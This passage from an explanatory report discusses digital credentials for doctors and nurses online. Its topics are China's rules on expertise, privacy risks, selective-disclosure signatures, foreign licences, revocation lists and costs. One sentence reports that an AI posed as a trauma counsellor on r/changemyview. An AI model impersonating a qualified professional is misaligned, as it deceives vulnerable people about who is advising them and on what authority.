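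*China Has Moved to Regulate Expertise Online* (Bajarin, 2026), an opinion piece in a medical journal, dates the rules to late 2025, as the viral posts do. Its main objection, which does not depend on the date, is that a state that decides who may speak as an expert can use that power to silence critics or protect established professionals. A hospital that has to consent to a doctor's account can withdraw its consent. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and it is hard to imagine his hospital approving a video on the subject.

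Bajarin prefers stronger rules on proof for professional claims, faster action against deception, and medical regulators who publicly correct false statements in their field. Saver's study of discipline by American medical boards found that they mostly lack the money and staff such corrections would need. A voluntary credential avoids most of Bajarin's objection, because a doctor without one can still speak. But it also gives up the main advantage of China's approach, which is that people can infer something from a missing credential.

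### Privacy and harassment

A badge that links an account to a register entry also helps hostile readers find the account holder. The American provider registry lists a practice address and telephone number, so someone angry about a doctor's video on vaccines could turn up at the practice. A nurse who writes anonymously about unsafe staffing may lose her job if the badge reveals her name. If people with good reasons like these stay out of the scheme, enrolment falls and honest accounts without a badge look less trustworthy.

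Signed credentials protect privacy better than number checks do, because the holder can show part of a credential without revealing the rest. The licensing body scrambles each field, such as name, licence number or profession, with random characters so that nobody can guess its contents, then signs the list of results. A nurse can prove her profession to a platform without giving her name by sending the readable field "registered nurse" and its random characters. The platform scrambles them the same way and checks that the result is on the signed list.

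On r/changemyview, where an AI posed as a trauma counsellor, a real counsellor could have proved her occupation this way and kept her pseudonym. But if the platform and the licensing body compared records, they could match the signature and identify her. The usual solution is to issue many copies of the credential, each with its own keys and signature, and use each copy once.

Governments can also separate identity from account names. China's state online identity service, running since July 2025, gives people a code of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details, under the regulation that set it up. Platforms learn less about the user, but the state issued the code and can match it to a person, so it offers little protection to anyone whose critics are in the government. The service confirms who someone is, but not what they are qualified to do.

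### Foreign licences and unlicensed trades

A video recorded in Manila can reach viewers in Madrid and Toronto. There is no world register of doctors, and a platform checking all of them would have to deal with well over a hundred licensing bodies, some of which have no online search. If it began with the countries whose registers are easiest to use, doctors from poorer countries would go without badges for years, and viewers could easily take that as a judgment on their competence.

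Since 2016, the EU's European Professional Card has given nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists an electronic certificate that their qualifications are recognised in another member state, and employers can check it online. The card does not cover doctors, although they often move between countries. Countries can also agree on credential formats more easily than on what a title means. Germany, for example, licenses *Heilpraktiker*, who practise alternative medicine without a medical degree, so a German credential could truthfully read "licensed health practitioner" for someone many viewers would not consider qualified.

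Many people who give health advice have no licence because their trade does not require one. In Britain the law protects the title "dietitian" but not "nutritionist", and anyone may call themselves a wellness coach. Members of the voluntary register of nutritionists could hold digital credentials, but viewers would need to know that the register is voluntary. Strict checks on doctors would probably lead some impostors to use unprotected titles instead. For example, a seller using an AI-made endocrinologist could relabel her a hormone coach in a few seconds and keep the same face and script.

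That would still be an improvement if the title "doctor" sells more than "coach" does, which the experiments on titles leave in doubt.

### Withdrawing a credential

When a board suspends a doctor, it corrects the register the same day or soon after. But the signature on a digital credential stored on the doctor's phone remains valid, so the board needs a way to cancel the credential.

One W3C method gives each credential a position in a list of at least 131,072 ones and zeros, which the licensing body publishes and updates. A one in the doctor's position means that the credential is no longer valid. The platform downloads the whole list, so the licensing body cannot tell which doctor the platform is checking. A list of the minimum length takes up only 16 kilobytes before compression, so a platform could fetch it every hour.

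Errors would spread just as quickly. Doctors sometimes drop off a register because they forgot to pay a fee, and if a badge vanished from a popular account for that reason, it would look like a disciplinary finding. The badge would also make real discipline more damaging, because even a temporary suspension under appeal would remove a mark of credibility in front of a million followers.

A military credential would rarely need cancelling, since nobody stops having served.

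### Who pays

Issuing digital credentials would probably cost a modest amount. The United States has roughly a million practising doctors and more than four million registered nurses. At an illustrative $10 to check each person and issue a credential, covering all of them would cost about $50 million, a fraction of what Kilo alone spent on marketing in 2025. Issuing credentials only on request would cost much less, because most doctors and nurses never post about health.

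Boards depend largely on licence fees, so without other funding, doctors and nurses would pay to protect the public from impostors. Charging each applicant would be fairer to those who stay off social media, but it would discourage enrolment, which the scheme badly needs. Platforms earn money from advertisements featuring false doctors and could pay licensing bodies a small fee for each check. They have no strong reason to volunteer, because they would lose the business of advertisers whose doctors failed the check.

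In the EU, governments are paying for the digital identity wallet, which removes much of the cost of putting credentials on phones. Medical regulators would still have to connect their registers to it. If they do so first for hospitals and other employers, which already have to confirm licences before hiring, social media platforms could use the same credentials at very little extra cost.
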